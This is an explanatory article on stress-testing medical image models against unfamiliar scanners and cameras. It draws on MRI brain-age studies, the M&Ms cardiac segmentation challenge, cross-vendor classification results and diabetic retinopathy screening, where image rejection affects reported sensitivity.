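# Stress-testing medical image models with unseen devices and simulated image corruptions

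## What changes when a medical image comes from a different device

Medical image models are programs that take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph and return a finding, such as a probability of disease or the outline of a tumour. They learn from thousands of labelled images made by particular machines, but hospitals use them on images from their own machines, which may differ. Stress testing means checking, before patients depend on the result, how a model behaves on images unlike the ones it learned from.

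Changing only the scanner can make a large difference to a model's output. In *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*, Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people twice on each of three MRI scanners, one made by GE and two by Siemens, within about four hours. Each person walked a few steps between the two scans on each machine. They then ran three public "brain age" models, which estimate a person's age from the scan; an estimate well above the true age may be a sign of disease damage. One of the three, DeepBrainNet, gave consistently lower ages for the GE scans than for the Siemens scans of the same people.

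Bos and colleagues report the smallest detectable change, which is the smallest difference between two readings that can confidently be attributed to a real change in the patient. For DeepBrainNet it was 2.4 years on a single scanner and 22.7 years across scanners. Earlier studies had put the effect of multiple sclerosis on brain age at 6 to 12 years, so switching scanners could make an unchanged brain appear to have aged that much, or hide ageing that had occurred. The other two models did better, at 5.6 and 6.6 years across scanners.

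DeepBrainNet's published results gave little warning of this. Its developers trained it on 11,729 people from 18 datasets, far more than either of the other models, and reported an average error of 3.7 years, against 4.9 for one of the models that later proved steadier. The 22.7 figure also pools three scanners. The two Siemens scanners agreed closely, and most of the disagreement was between GE and Siemens. On any one scanner, DeepBrainNet still put people with multiple sclerosis about five years above healthy volunteers. A constant offset does little harm unless someone compares readings across scanners or applies the same cut-off to all of them.

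### How a device leaves its mark

A device can affect an image through its sensor, its settings, the maker's processing software and the compression of the saved file.

In MRI, the operator's choice of timings determines how bright each tissue appears. All three scanners in the Amsterdam study produced nominally the same kind of image at the same resolution, but their settings differed. The GE scanner waited 450 milliseconds after its preparatory radio pulse and then tipped the tissue's magnetisation by 12 degrees, while the Siemens scanners waited 900 milliseconds and tipped it by 8 degrees. Such differences alter the contrast between grey and white matter.

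X-ray images depend heavily on how the detector's readings are converted to shades of grey. CT scanners report values on a calibrated scale, but plain X-ray has no universal standard, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*. They trained a model to grade breast density on mammograms from one scanner and tested it on mammograms from another, preparing the same test images in three ways and leaving the model's weights unchanged. With the full range of pixel values, the model's AUC (a measure of ranking, explained below, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.52. Clamping the values to the display window, the range a radiologist's screen would show, raised it to 0.80, and a fitted tone curve raised it to 0.89. However, the tone curve required labelled images from the second scanner, which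 a hospital with a newly delivered machine would not have.

"Device" has to mean the hardware together with its configuration, because processing software can differ even between identical machines. *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* describes two X-ray units of the same GE model in one Cambridge hospital trust with different processing settings, chosen by the radiologists.

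Photography adds lenses, lighting and usually JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space. Cameras also vary within a single service. Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, list seven camera models in Thailand's national screening programme for diabetic eye disease. But even a large change of medium can do little harm. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* describes a tuberculosis detector that was tested on digital chest X-rays and then on smartphone JPEGs of the same X-rays on film. The AUC fell from 0.951 to 0.937, a statistically significant loss that the researchers thought might not matter clinically.

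### Separating the device from the patients

The standard vocabulary comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), which treats an image X as an imperfect measurement of the patient's true anatomy Z. A model must predict a label Y, such as a diagnosis, from X. Acquisition shift is a change between training and use in how images are produced from anatomy, so that the same Z tends to produce a different X. *RadEdit* (2023) includes changes in scanner software, imaging protocols, patient positioning and markings on the image. Castro and colleagues distinguish acquisition shift from four other changes.

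| Type of shift | What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How anatomy becomes an image | P(X given Z) | A new scanner or protocol |
| Population | The people in front of the machine | P(Z) | Older patients |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | P(Y) | Screening instead of a specialist clinic |
| Annotation | How experts label the same image | P(Y given X) | A different grading policy |
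| Manifestation | How the disease shows in the body | P(Z given Y) | The same disease with different visible signs |

Images from a new hospital usually differ in several ways at once. In the dermatology task of *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), the training images came from clinics in the United States and the external test images came from Australia and New Zealand. The imaging technology, the patients, the frequency of diseases and the season all changed. If a model does worse on such a test, the result doesn't show how much of the drop the camera caused.

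The distinction also matters when repairing a model. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, note that a new device and a change in disease frequency can affect a model's outputs in similar ways. Recalibrating the outputs often corrects for a change in disease frequency, but the method assumes that nothing else has changed, and it can make matters much worse when the device is new. Outputs are also unreliable for detecting device changes. With 250 mammography exams, a statistical test that compared model outputs detected only 25% of the changes in scanner mix that the researchers had introduced, while nearly all the tests that compared image features detected at least 80%.

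### Three ways to test for it

The simplest way to judge a model is to use an ordinary test set of images held back at random from the same source as the training images. These images come from the same devices in the same proportions, so they provide almost no information about how the model will perform on a new device. Researchers have three main alternatives.

A *held-out device test* uses real images from a vendor, scanner or camera type that was absent from training. The result is usually summarized as the device gap, which is performance on the unseen device minus performance on the training devices. A negative gap means the model performs worse on the unseen device. A major strength of this design is that the images and the device are both real, but different devices are generally used on different patients. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared vendors across MRI, CT and X-ray in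 *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* and named patient differences as a possible confounder of their results.

Matching helps, but it leaves fewer images for testing. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) selected X-rays from the unseen scanner for a pneumonia task so that pneumonia status and age group followed the same distribution as in the comparison set. They began with a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. After setting aside the training images and matching, they had 2,542 images left for one of their scanner tests, of which 153 showed pneumonia. Matching on age and diagnosis also leaves other differences in place, such as how ill the patients were.

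*Paired acquisition* means imaging the same person or specimen on two or more devices, as in the Amsterdam study, so that differences between patients don't affect the comparison. The ON-Harmony project, described in the *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026), scanned 20 people on at least six MRI scanners each, using eight scanners from three vendors in total. Repeat scans of one person on the same machine differed far less than scans of different people, but scans of one person on different machines often varied about as much as scans of different people.

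Few datasets include images of the same people from different devices. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of methods for reducing differences between scanners, describes such data as costly and limited by the number of available participants. Lu and colleagues consider collecting pairs across X-ray vendors impractical, and a second mammogram also means a second dose of radiation. Many of the volunteers are healthy, so the data can show that a model's output changed between devices without showing a missed diagnosis. Retinal photography is easier on patients. *Clinical validation of a smartphone-based retinal camera for diabetic retinopathy screening* covers 327 people with diabetes, each photographed with both a handheld and a tabletop camera.

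The third design, *simulated corruption*, needs no second device and little beyond ordinary test images and computing time. The tester blurs the images, adds noise, changes the contrast or compresses them, usually at several severity levels numbered from 1 to 5. The patients stay the same and the correct label should too, so any drop in performance must come from the corruption. Averaging the results over corruptions and levels gives a corruption score.

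Testers who simulate image corruptions have no assurance that the corruptions resemble the effects of a real device. Stammel and colleagues explain that severity is hard to choose. A weak change may have no measurable effect, a strong one may produce images that no scanner would make, and the right level probably varies with the corruption, the dataset and the model. They raise another objection that seems at least as serious. Developers routinely blur and recolour images during training to make their models more robust, so a test that uses similar changes may partly measure how well a model handles changes it was trained on.

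### The measures

Most diagnostic models return a score, and a case counts as positive if its score is above a chosen decision threshold. For example, hChestXR, the chest X-ray product examined in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, returns scores from 1 to 100, and the manufacturer set the threshold at 50. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a model classifies as positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as negative.

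In an invented example with a threshold of 50, 100 of 1,000 people have the disease. On the old scanner, 90 of the 100 people with the disease and 90 of the 900 without it score above 50, so sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. A new scanner lowers every score by 10 points, so people who scored between 51 and 60 on the old one no longer exceed the threshold. If that group includes 20 people with the disease and 45 without it, the model misses 20 more cases, sensitivity falls to 70%, and specificity rises to 95%.

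Subtracting 10 from every score would not change the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. A study that reports only AUC can therefore miss a device problem that would harm patients when a fixed threshold is used.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among cases given a 20% risk, for example, about one in five should have the disease. A uniform drop in scores also spoils calibration, and so can a change in disease frequency, even when the device stays the same. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) shows that common summary measures such as accuracy and the F1 score also change with disease frequency. On the old scanner in the example, half of the 180 positive results were correct. In a screening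 population where only 10 in 1,000 people have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 9 correct positives and 99 false alarms per 1,000 people.

Models that draw outlines are usually measured by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and reference outlines, divided by the sum of their sizes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In *Improved inter-scanner MS lesion segmentation by adversarial training on longitudinal data*, Billast, Meyer and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions by imitating a program approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Against experts' outlines of 20 scans, the network scored 0.72 and the approved program 0.71. They then ran both on scans of ten patients who had each been scanned on three different scanners. Despite the similar Dice scores, the network's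 total lesion volumes for the same patient differed between scanners by an average of 4,557 cubic millimetres, about twice the approved program's 2,077.

### Equal scores, different models

Those were two different kinds of program, but the same thing can happen to models that differ only in their random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training, typically the network's starting weights and the order of the images, so a different seed gives a different model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on the ordinary test set. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data. Similarly, 3 and 7 satisfy the equation x + y = 10, and so do 5 and 5, so checking the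 sum cannot distinguish between the two pairs.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a model learns a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Their example is a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. If the ink improves predictions in the training data, every well-trained model should learn to use it, and all of them should fail when it is gone. With underspecification, the faults differ from one random seed to the next. The group trained ten retinal models that differed only in their seeds, and their results varied more on a camera type absent from training than on familiar ones.

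A stress test helps someone choose between such equally accurate variants only if it separates them and the differences match those on a real device. This raises two questions: do simulated corruptions predict failures on real devices, and can either simulated corruptions or held-out devices separate models that perform equally well on ordinary test data? The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the other is no. For example, a blur that lowers every variant's score by five points might match the average loss on a new scanner without helping a hospital decide which variant to install. A corruption that badly understates the loss might still rank the variants correctly.

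## Scanner vendors left out of training in MRI, CT and X-ray

In radiology, a held-out device test usually leaves a manufacturer's scanners out of training. A few companies make most hospital scanners, and image files normally record the maker, so researchers can sort an existing collection by vendor without new scans. The 2020 M&Ms (multi-centre, multi-vendor and multi-disease) challenge applied this test to heart MRI. Teams trained models on labelled scans from two manufacturers, and the organisers tested the models on scans from four.

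### The M&Ms challenge

A heart MRI of this kind is a stack of about 10 to 13 slices across the heart, each filmed through one heartbeat. The models had to outline the cavities of the left and right ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) and the myocardium (the muscular wall of the left ventricle). They did this both when the heart is full and when it has contracted, because cardiologists compare the two volumes to work out how much blood each beat pumps.

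Published patient counts differ. The organisers, Campello, Gkontra and colleagues (2021), count 375 in *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation*, with 175 for training, 40 for validation and 160 for the final test. One team's paper, *Disentangled Representations for Domain-generalized Cardiac Segmentation* (2020), gives 350 because it also counts 25 unlabelled training patients as part of the test set. Later users of the data often give 345. *Deformable Image Registration for Self-supervised Cardiac Phase Detection* (2025) says those 345 came only from Spain and Germany, but the organisers also list 29 patients from Montreal. The public release probably lacks the Montreal patients, which would explain 29 of the 30 missing patients.

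The training set had 75 labelled patients scanned on Siemens machines at one Barcelona hospital, and 75 scanned on Philips machines in Barcelona and Hamburg. It also had 25 patients scanned on GE machines, whose images came without outlines, and none scanned on Canon machines. The test set had 40 patients for each of the four manufacturers.

For the final test, the organisers ran the teams' programs themselves, so the teams never saw the test images. But each team could have its model scored up to seven times on the validation patients, ten of whom had been scanned on Canon machines. Some teams may therefore have tuned their models using a little feedback on scans from Canon, the "unseen" vendor.

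Fourteen teams completed the challenge with a published method. *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI* (Full, Isensee and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning entry. For comparison, the organisers trained a plain U-Net, the standard type of network for outlining structures. Campello and colleagues report these Dice scores for the winning entry and the U-Net:

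| Model and structure | Siemens | Philips | GE (no labels in training) | Canon (absent from training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, left ventricle | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Winner, myocardium | 0.857 | 0.876 | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| Winner, right ventricle | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| Plain U-Net, left ventricle | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.894 |
| Plain U-Net, myocardium | 0.834 | 0.850 | 0.790 | 0.813 |
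| Plain U-Net, right ventricle | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.800 | 0.870 |

Averaged over the three structures, the winner scored 0.891 on the two labelled vendors and 0.876 on Canon, a device gap of about -0.015. The myocardium score fell most, from an average of 0.867 to 0.838. This loss is modest, as the winner's myocardium score also differed by 0.019 between Siemens and Philips, both of which it had trained on.

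More surprisingly, the plain U-Net lost 0.052 on GE but only 0.011 on Canon, even though nobody had trained on Canon images. Campello and colleagues credit data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) with narrowing the gap between vendors. Their figures support this for GE, but on Canon the winner's gap was no smaller than the plain U-Net's. The winner scored higher than the plain U-Net throughout, and its improvement on Canon was about the same as on the training vendors.

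These gaps probably understate how much worse the entries do on a completely unfamiliar machine. Of the 40 Siemens test patients, 24 came from Montreal, which supplied no training images and used a different Siemens model with twice the magnetic field strength of the one in Barcelona. The entries did worse on the Montreal patients than on the Barcelona ones, which lowered the score for Siemens, the "familiar" vendor, and so narrowed its gap with Canon.

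### What the best entries did

The top three teams all used nnU-Net, which automatically configures a U-Net for each dataset. They augmented the training data with rotated and stretched copies of the images and with copies that had altered brightness, contrast or noise. Some also used histogram matching, which adjusts the grey levels of one image to resemble those of another. Three other teams tried domain adaptation, which here meant training the model so that its features, or the images themselves, no longer revealed the vendor. None of the three beat the teams that relied on augmentation, but nnU-Net may partly explain this. The top seven teams had similar scores, and half of the 14 teams did worse than the organisers' baselines.

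The weaker entries' scores fell most for the right ventricle, which has a more complicated shape. Three of them scored between 0.65 and 0.69 for it on Canon images. The last-placed entry scored 0.147, but its score on Siemens images was already low, at 0.492.

A model with a small device gap can still score lower than others on the new device. Aristra's entry did slightly better on Canon than on the training vendors, averaging 0.837 against 0.829, but the winner scored well above it on the same Canon patients, at 0.876. Someone choosing a model for a Canon scanner would care about the Canon score, and the gap is mainly useful for judging how far to trust results from familiar machines.

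Which model does better can depend on which vendor is missing. Two of the middle entries, from teams at Berkeley and Oxford, did almost equally well on the labelled vendors, with averages of 0.876 and 0.879. The Berkeley model did better on Canon, by 0.868 to 0.849, but the Oxford model did better on GE, by 0.857 to 0.842. A hospital that chose between them using the Canon results would have picked the model that scored lower on GE, though the differences are small for 40 patients per vendor and could be partly chance.

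### The choice of training vendor

Full and colleagues compared the two labelled vendors before submitting their entry. They trained one model on 50 patients scanned on Siemens machines, another on 50 scanned on Philips machines and a third on 25 of each, then tested all three on the same held-back patients. Each model had 50 training patients, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences in their results.

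With basic augmentation, the Siemens model scored 0.890 on Siemens images and 0.841 on Philips images. The Philips model scored 0.902 on Philips images but 0.613 on Siemens images. The mixed model did well on both, at 0.885 and 0.900. Testing on the other manufacturer's images therefore lowered the Siemens model's score by about 0.05 and the Philips model's by about 0.29. Full and colleagues say they can't explain this asymmetry or predict when it will arise.

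Performance on the unseen vendor's images also depended on the network's normalization layers, which rescale the values inside the network as an image passes through. The default in nnU-Net rescales each image by its own statistics, whereas batch normalization uses statistics gathered over many training images. Full and colleagues compared the two, using extensive augmentation with both. The two versions of the Philips-trained model scored almost the same on Philips images (0.906 and 0.905), but on Siemens images the default version scored 0.581 and the batch-normalized version 0.846.

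An ordinary test set would have given no reason to prefer either version, but their scores on the Siemens images differed clearly, even with only 15 test patients per vendor. The size of the gap depended on which manufacturer was left out. When trained on Siemens images and tested on Philips images, the two versions scored 0.851 and 0.874, a difference a developer might reasonably have ignored. The versions also differed by design, so this experiment doesn't show whether testing on an unseen vendor would distinguish models that differ only in their random seed.

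Adding a few labelled images from the new vendor to the training set helps a great deal. Full and colleagues gradually added patients from the new vendor, and performance stopped improving after about 15 patients.

### After 2020

A follow-up challenge, M&Ms-2, focused on the right ventricle and added a second view, along the length of the heart. It covered 360 patients from three Spanish hospitals, scanned on nine machines made by Siemens, GE and Philips. *Deep Learning Segmentation of the Right Ventricle in Cardiac MRI* (Martín-Isla, Campello and colleagues, 2023) presents the results. According to its abstract, nnU-Net again did best overall, although models that combined the two views captured additional information.

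M&Ms-2 is less useful as a test of scanners because its organisers deliberately left out diseases. As *Transforming Heart Chamber Imaging* (2024) explains, the training set had no patients with a dilated right ventricle or with tricuspid regurgitation, a leak in the valve on the heart's right side. A poor result on the test patients could come from an unfamiliar disease as easily as from an unfamiliar machine. (Another cardiac challenge, CMRxMotion, dealt with patients' movement during the scan.)

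Both collections were still in use in late 2025. *PULSE* (2025), a model that outlines the heart and also diagnoses disease, draws on M&Ms-2 and three other public datasets. Using images from several vendors does not by itself test a model on a vendor left out of training. The M&Ms scores are a poor guide to the vendor gap in 2025 or 2026 because the 2020 teams worked under limits that today's developers don't face. They had 150 labelled patients and less than three months, and the rules barred them from using other data or pre-trained models. Today's models may have a smaller gap, but only a new test with a vendor held out can establish that.

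### Comparing MRI, CT and X-ray

Guo and colleagues tested how much a scanner's manufacturer affects image classification models, and whether the effect depends on the type of scan. They divided each of seven public datasets into two groups by manufacturer. In four of the datasets, the second group combined all the other manufacturers. Within each group, they randomly assigned two thirds of the patients to training, one sixth to validation and one sixth to testing. They trained one model on each group and tested it on both groups' test images, which gave 14 comparisons across the datasets. They repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds and averaged the AUCs.

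| Images and task | Training scanners | AUC, same group | AUC, other group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, tumour in slice | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 | -0.286 |
| Prostate MRI, tumour in slice | Other makers | 0.692 | 0.657 | -0.035 |
| Breast MRI, cancer stage above 2 | GE | 0.836 | 0.764 | -0.072 |
| Breast MRI, cancer stage above 2 | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.796 | +0.005 |
| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | Maker "3" | 0.898 | 0.880 | -0.018 |
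| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | Maker "5" | 0.917 | 0.801 | -0.116 |
| Kidney CT, tumour in slice | Other makers | 0.819 | 0.763 | -0.056 |
| Lung CT, malignant nodule | GE | 0.932 | 0.900 | -0.032 |
| Lung CT, malignant nodule | Other makers | 0.943 | 0.895 | -0.048 |
| Head and neck CT, tumour in slice | GE | 0.942 | 0.924 | -0.018 |
| Head and neck CT, tumour in slice | Other makers | 0.943 | 0.928 | -0.015 |
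| Throat CT, papillomavirus status | GE | 0.749 | 0.751 | +0.002 |
| Throat CT, papillomavirus status | Toshiba | 0.725 | 0.738 | +0.013 |

The table gives 13 of the 14 comparisons and omits the kidney models trained on Siemens scans. Guo and colleagues report a loss in all but three cases, and all three exceptions are in the table, so the omitted result must be a loss. The published CT average of -0.02 implies that this loss was smaller than 0.05.

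On average, the AUC fell by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and about 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues attribute this ranking to the fact that MRI has many adjustable settings, while CT is more standardized. Their explanation is sensible, but the averages are weak evidence for it.

Most of the MRI figure comes from a single result, the fall from 0.791 to 0.505 on prostate scans. The other three MRI results average -0.034, which is about half the X-ray loss and not far from the CT loss. The X-ray average is just as fragile, since it comes from one dataset with one small loss and one large one. In the prostate result, the models did no better than chance on the other makers' scans. But in an appendix on mixing scanners in the training set, Guo and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, with Siemens-trained prostate models transferring well and the others not. These descriptions can't both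 be right, and the ranking of the three types of scan rests largely on this dataset.

In the head and neck task, the standard deviation across the ten seeds was about 0.01 on the familiar scanners and 0.056 on the unfamiliar ones, although the mean fell by less than 0.02. Models trained by the same procedure therefore varied much more in performance on the new scanners, as expected from underspecification. In the breast task, however, the standard deviation on the Siemens test images was 0.138 whether the models had trained on Siemens or GE images, so the spread there probably came from the test images rather than the change of scanner.

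### Separating a hard test set from an unfamiliar scanner

Because the patients differ between devices, one of the two test sets may simply be harder. Because Guo and colleagues trained a model on each group, their table allows a rough correction. Write R(j,k) for the AUC of a model trained on vendor j and tested on vendor k. The device gap then splits into two parts:

R(j,k) - R(j,j) = [R(j,k) - R(k,k)] + [R(k,k) - R(j,j)]

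The first bracket compares two models on the same vendor's test images, one trained on that vendor's images and one trained on the other vendor's. It estimates how much performance is lost by leaving the vendor out of training. The second bracket compares how well each model does on images from the vendor it was trained on, which is a sign of how hard the two test sets are.

The breast model trained on GE images scored 0.072 lower on Siemens images than on GE images. A model trained on Siemens images scored only 0.791 on the Siemens test set, so 0.027 of the drop came from the unfamiliar vendor and the remaining 0.045 from the harder test set. The Siemens-trained model scored 0.005 higher on GE images than on Siemens images because the GE test set was easier. On those GE images, it scored 0.040 below the GE-trained model, which reached 0.836.

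By the same calculation, unfamiliarity lowered the prostate models' performance by 0.187 and 0.134. Both directions in the prostate dataset are therefore unusual, although only one stands out in the table. Leaving out both prostate results gives an MRI average of -0.034, the same as leaving out one.

The correction also has a weakness, because the two models being compared learned from different patients, and one group might be larger or have clearer cases. In the throat cancer task, for instance, the GE-trained models scored 0.751 on Toshiba images, better than the 0.725 of models trained on Toshiba. Full and colleagues avoided at least differences in size by training every model on 50 patients.

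### Noise in training

The best M&Ms entries routinely used blur, noise and contrast changes. Guo and colleagues tested the simplest of these, random Gaussian noise, by itself, adding it to the training images at ten strengths in three of their datasets. It never improved performance on other scanners, and it also harmed performance on familiar ones.

The two findings are compatible. The M&Ms teams combined noise with changes in brightness and contrast, which resemble the differences between MRI machines more closely than random noise does. Guo and colleagues may also have used too much noise. They standardized every image to a standard deviation of 1, and their weakest noise also had a standard deviation of 1. If they added the noise after standardizing, even the weakest noise varied as much as the image itself. Their result is good evidence that adding noise alone does not prepare a model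 for a change of scanner, but it is only weak evidence about subtler noise or augmentation in general.

### Confounding and rotation

Splitting data by vendor can also split it by hospital. In M&Ms, every GE patient came from one Barcelona hospital and every Canon patient from another. The Canon images had finer pixels, 0.85 millimetres across compared with 1.2 to 1.45 for the labelled training images. A different hospital might have set the same machine differently.

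The GE patients also had a different mix of diseases. Of the 75, 19 had heart disease caused by high blood pressure and none had dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart becomes enlarged and pumps weakly. At the Barcelona hospital that supplied the Siemens training images, 37 of 96 patients had dilated cardiomyopathy. The entries generally outlined hearts with this condition better than hearts with rarer ones, so the mix of diseases may explain some of the drop in performance on GE images.

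A clinician at each hospital drew the first outlines, so differences between clinicians could also have been mistaken for differences between scanners. The organisers reduced this risk by having four researchers, working in pairs, revise all the outlines under one set of rules.

Five of the seven datasets in Guo and colleagues' study each came from a single institution, which removes differences between hospitals but not between patients, since a hospital may send its sickest patients to one machine and its routine referrals to another. The prostate scans, which produced the largest loss in performance, came from three Dutch centres, so splitting them by manufacturer may partly have split them by hospital.

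Leave-one-vendor-out testing partly addresses this problem by holding out each manufacturer in turn. With four vendors, the researcher trains four models, each on three vendors' images, and tests each model on the fourth. The M&Ms organisers held out only Canon completely. Their plain U-Net lost about 1% of its Dice score on Canon but 6% on GE, so it would have looked safe if judged on Canon alone. Rotating the held-out vendor would also have exposed the difference between Full and colleagues' two normalization methods, which was obvious when Siemens was left out but slight when Philips was.

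The results of a rotation are best reported separately for each vendor, because an average over four vendors can look acceptable even when the model fails badly on one. Four vendors also give only four observations of how a model might perform on a new device, no matter how many patients each contributes. The rotation also tests models that are unlikely to be used in practice, because a developer with images from all four vendors would normally train the final model on all of them.

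Leaving out each vendor in turn can't separate the vendor's effect from the hospital's if each vendor's images come from only one hospital, because every round changes both. Including at least two hospitals per vendor helps, as the drop between Barcelona and Montreal on Siemens machines shows. Eliminating patient differences requires paired acquisition, which in pathology means scanning the same slide on both scanners.

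## Retinal cameras and image quality in diabetic retinopathy screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a major cause of blindness, but early treatment can save sight, so health services screen people with diabetes by photographing their retinas.

A new camera can cause three kinds of failure. The software may reject the photograph as too poor to assess, give systematically higher or lower scores, or miss disease. Using eye drops or retaking the photograph may fix a rejection, and a new decision threshold may correct a shift in scores, but none of these helps if the diseased part of the retina is outside the picture.

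### The task and the cameras

Graders usually rate each eye on a five-step scale: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe, and proliferative, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. They also look for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the macula, the part of the retina used for detailed vision. Screening programmes typically refer a patient to a specialist for moderate or worse retinopathy, or for macular oedema. Screening software therefore returns a yes-or-no result for referral, though most systems can also return "ungradable".

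A tabletop camera has a rest that steadies the patient's head. Handheld and smartphone-based cameras are cheaper and easier to carry, but harder to keep aligned with the eye. Many cameras capture about 45 degrees of the retina in one photograph. Some programmes take one photograph centred on the macula, others add one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and a research protocol uses seven. Cameras also process colour differently, which could matter because small haemorrhages are dark red spots on an orange-red background. But when a clinic changes cameras, the lens and sensor change along with the colour processing, so comparing two cameras doesn't isolate the effect of colour processing.

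Dilating the pupil with eye drops lets in more light, but it takes time and blurs the patient's vision for hours, so many programmes try without it first. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, which used a handheld camera, 31.0% of 700 people with diabetes had at least one eye that a physician could not grade from undilated photographs. After dilation, the figure was 11.4%. Graders also do not always agree on which images are usable. In *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, which also used undilated handheld photographs, one grader accepted 74.7% of the images and another 76.7%.

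Handheld cameras are often used in different settings from tabletop ones. In an Indian programme described in *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models*, staff used a tabletop camera in health centres and a smartphone-based camera in the community, so the two sets of photographs differ in setting as well as camera.

### When the software rejects the photograph

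In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using Google's retinopathy software. They found that the model required better images than busy clinics with few resources could consistently supply. According to an MIT Technology Review article on the study, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, and nurses often took the photographs in poor light. The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Some nurses saw no sign of disease in the rejected photographs and thought these visits unnecessary, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing the images.

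Rejections were still common in a much larger deployment in India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) evaluated ARDA, a Google system that had by then screened more than 600,000 people. They sampled one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, and US ophthalmologists graded the sample. ARDA rejected 947 photographs (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists considered 596 (13.1%) ungradable. At least 351 of the images ARDA rejected were therefore good enough for a human to grade.

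ARDA rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that clouding of the eye's lens and pupils that do not dilate fully may explain the difference. The main results combine photographs from Topcon, CrystalVue and Forus cameras, so they don't show whether the rejection rate differed between cameras.

Google had set a strict quality requirement so that the diagnostic model would receive better images, but a lenient requirement also has risks. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, another Indian study, reports that human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, while the software rejected only four. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, and the software returned a result for all 21. A low rejection rate can therefore mean that the photographs are good or that the software isn't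 checking them properly.

### How rejected patients change the reported sensitivity

Researchers often leave ungradable photographs out of their accuracy figures. A study in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, measured accuracy only on images in the highest of three quality grades. Excluding images makes little difference when nearly all of them are usable. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* tested the screening program EyeArt with a tabletop Topcon camera, and only 4 of 1,996 images were ungradable. The effect can be large when rejection rates are like those in Thailand and India.

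In a summary published by the US regulator, the FDA (2023), EyeArt's maker, Eyenuk, reported a study of 188 eyes with more than mild retinopathy and 1,093 without it. From photographs taken without dilating the pupils, EyeArt could not analyse 149 of these eyes, 20 with the disease and 129 without it. It detected the disease in 159 of the 168 affected eyes that it could analyse. Its sensitivity and specificity depend on how the 149 unanalysed eyes are counted.

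| Treatment of the 149 rejected eyes | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 159/168 = 94.6% | 828/964 = 85.9% |
| Not referred, so any disease is missed | 159/188 = 84.6% | 957/1,093 = 87.6% |
| All referred to a specialist | 179/188 = 95.2% | 828/1,093 = 75.8% |

The software's results are the same in every row. The summary reports only the first pair of figures for undilated photographs; the other two can be calculated from its counts. A clinic that sent the rejected patients home would miss 29 diseased eyes, while the 94.6% figure implies it would miss about 10.

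The calculation also works in general. Let s be the sensitivity on accepted images and g the share of diseased eyes whose images the software accepts. Then:

- sensitivity if rejected eyes are not referred = g × s
- sensitivity if rejected eyes are all referred = g × s + (1 - g)

In the example, g is 168/188, or 0.894. If a clinic's software accepted images from only 80% of diseased eyes and detected disease in 95% of those, the clinic would miss 24% of all diseased eyes unless it followed up on the ones whose images were rejected.

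Counting rejected patients as referred is the most realistic choice when the clinic does refer them, as the Indian sites using ARDA did. It also makes medical sense, because dense cataract often makes images ungradable and patients with dense cataract need to see an eye doctor. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam*, a study of human graders, kept ungradable images in its analysis partly because of this link to cataract.

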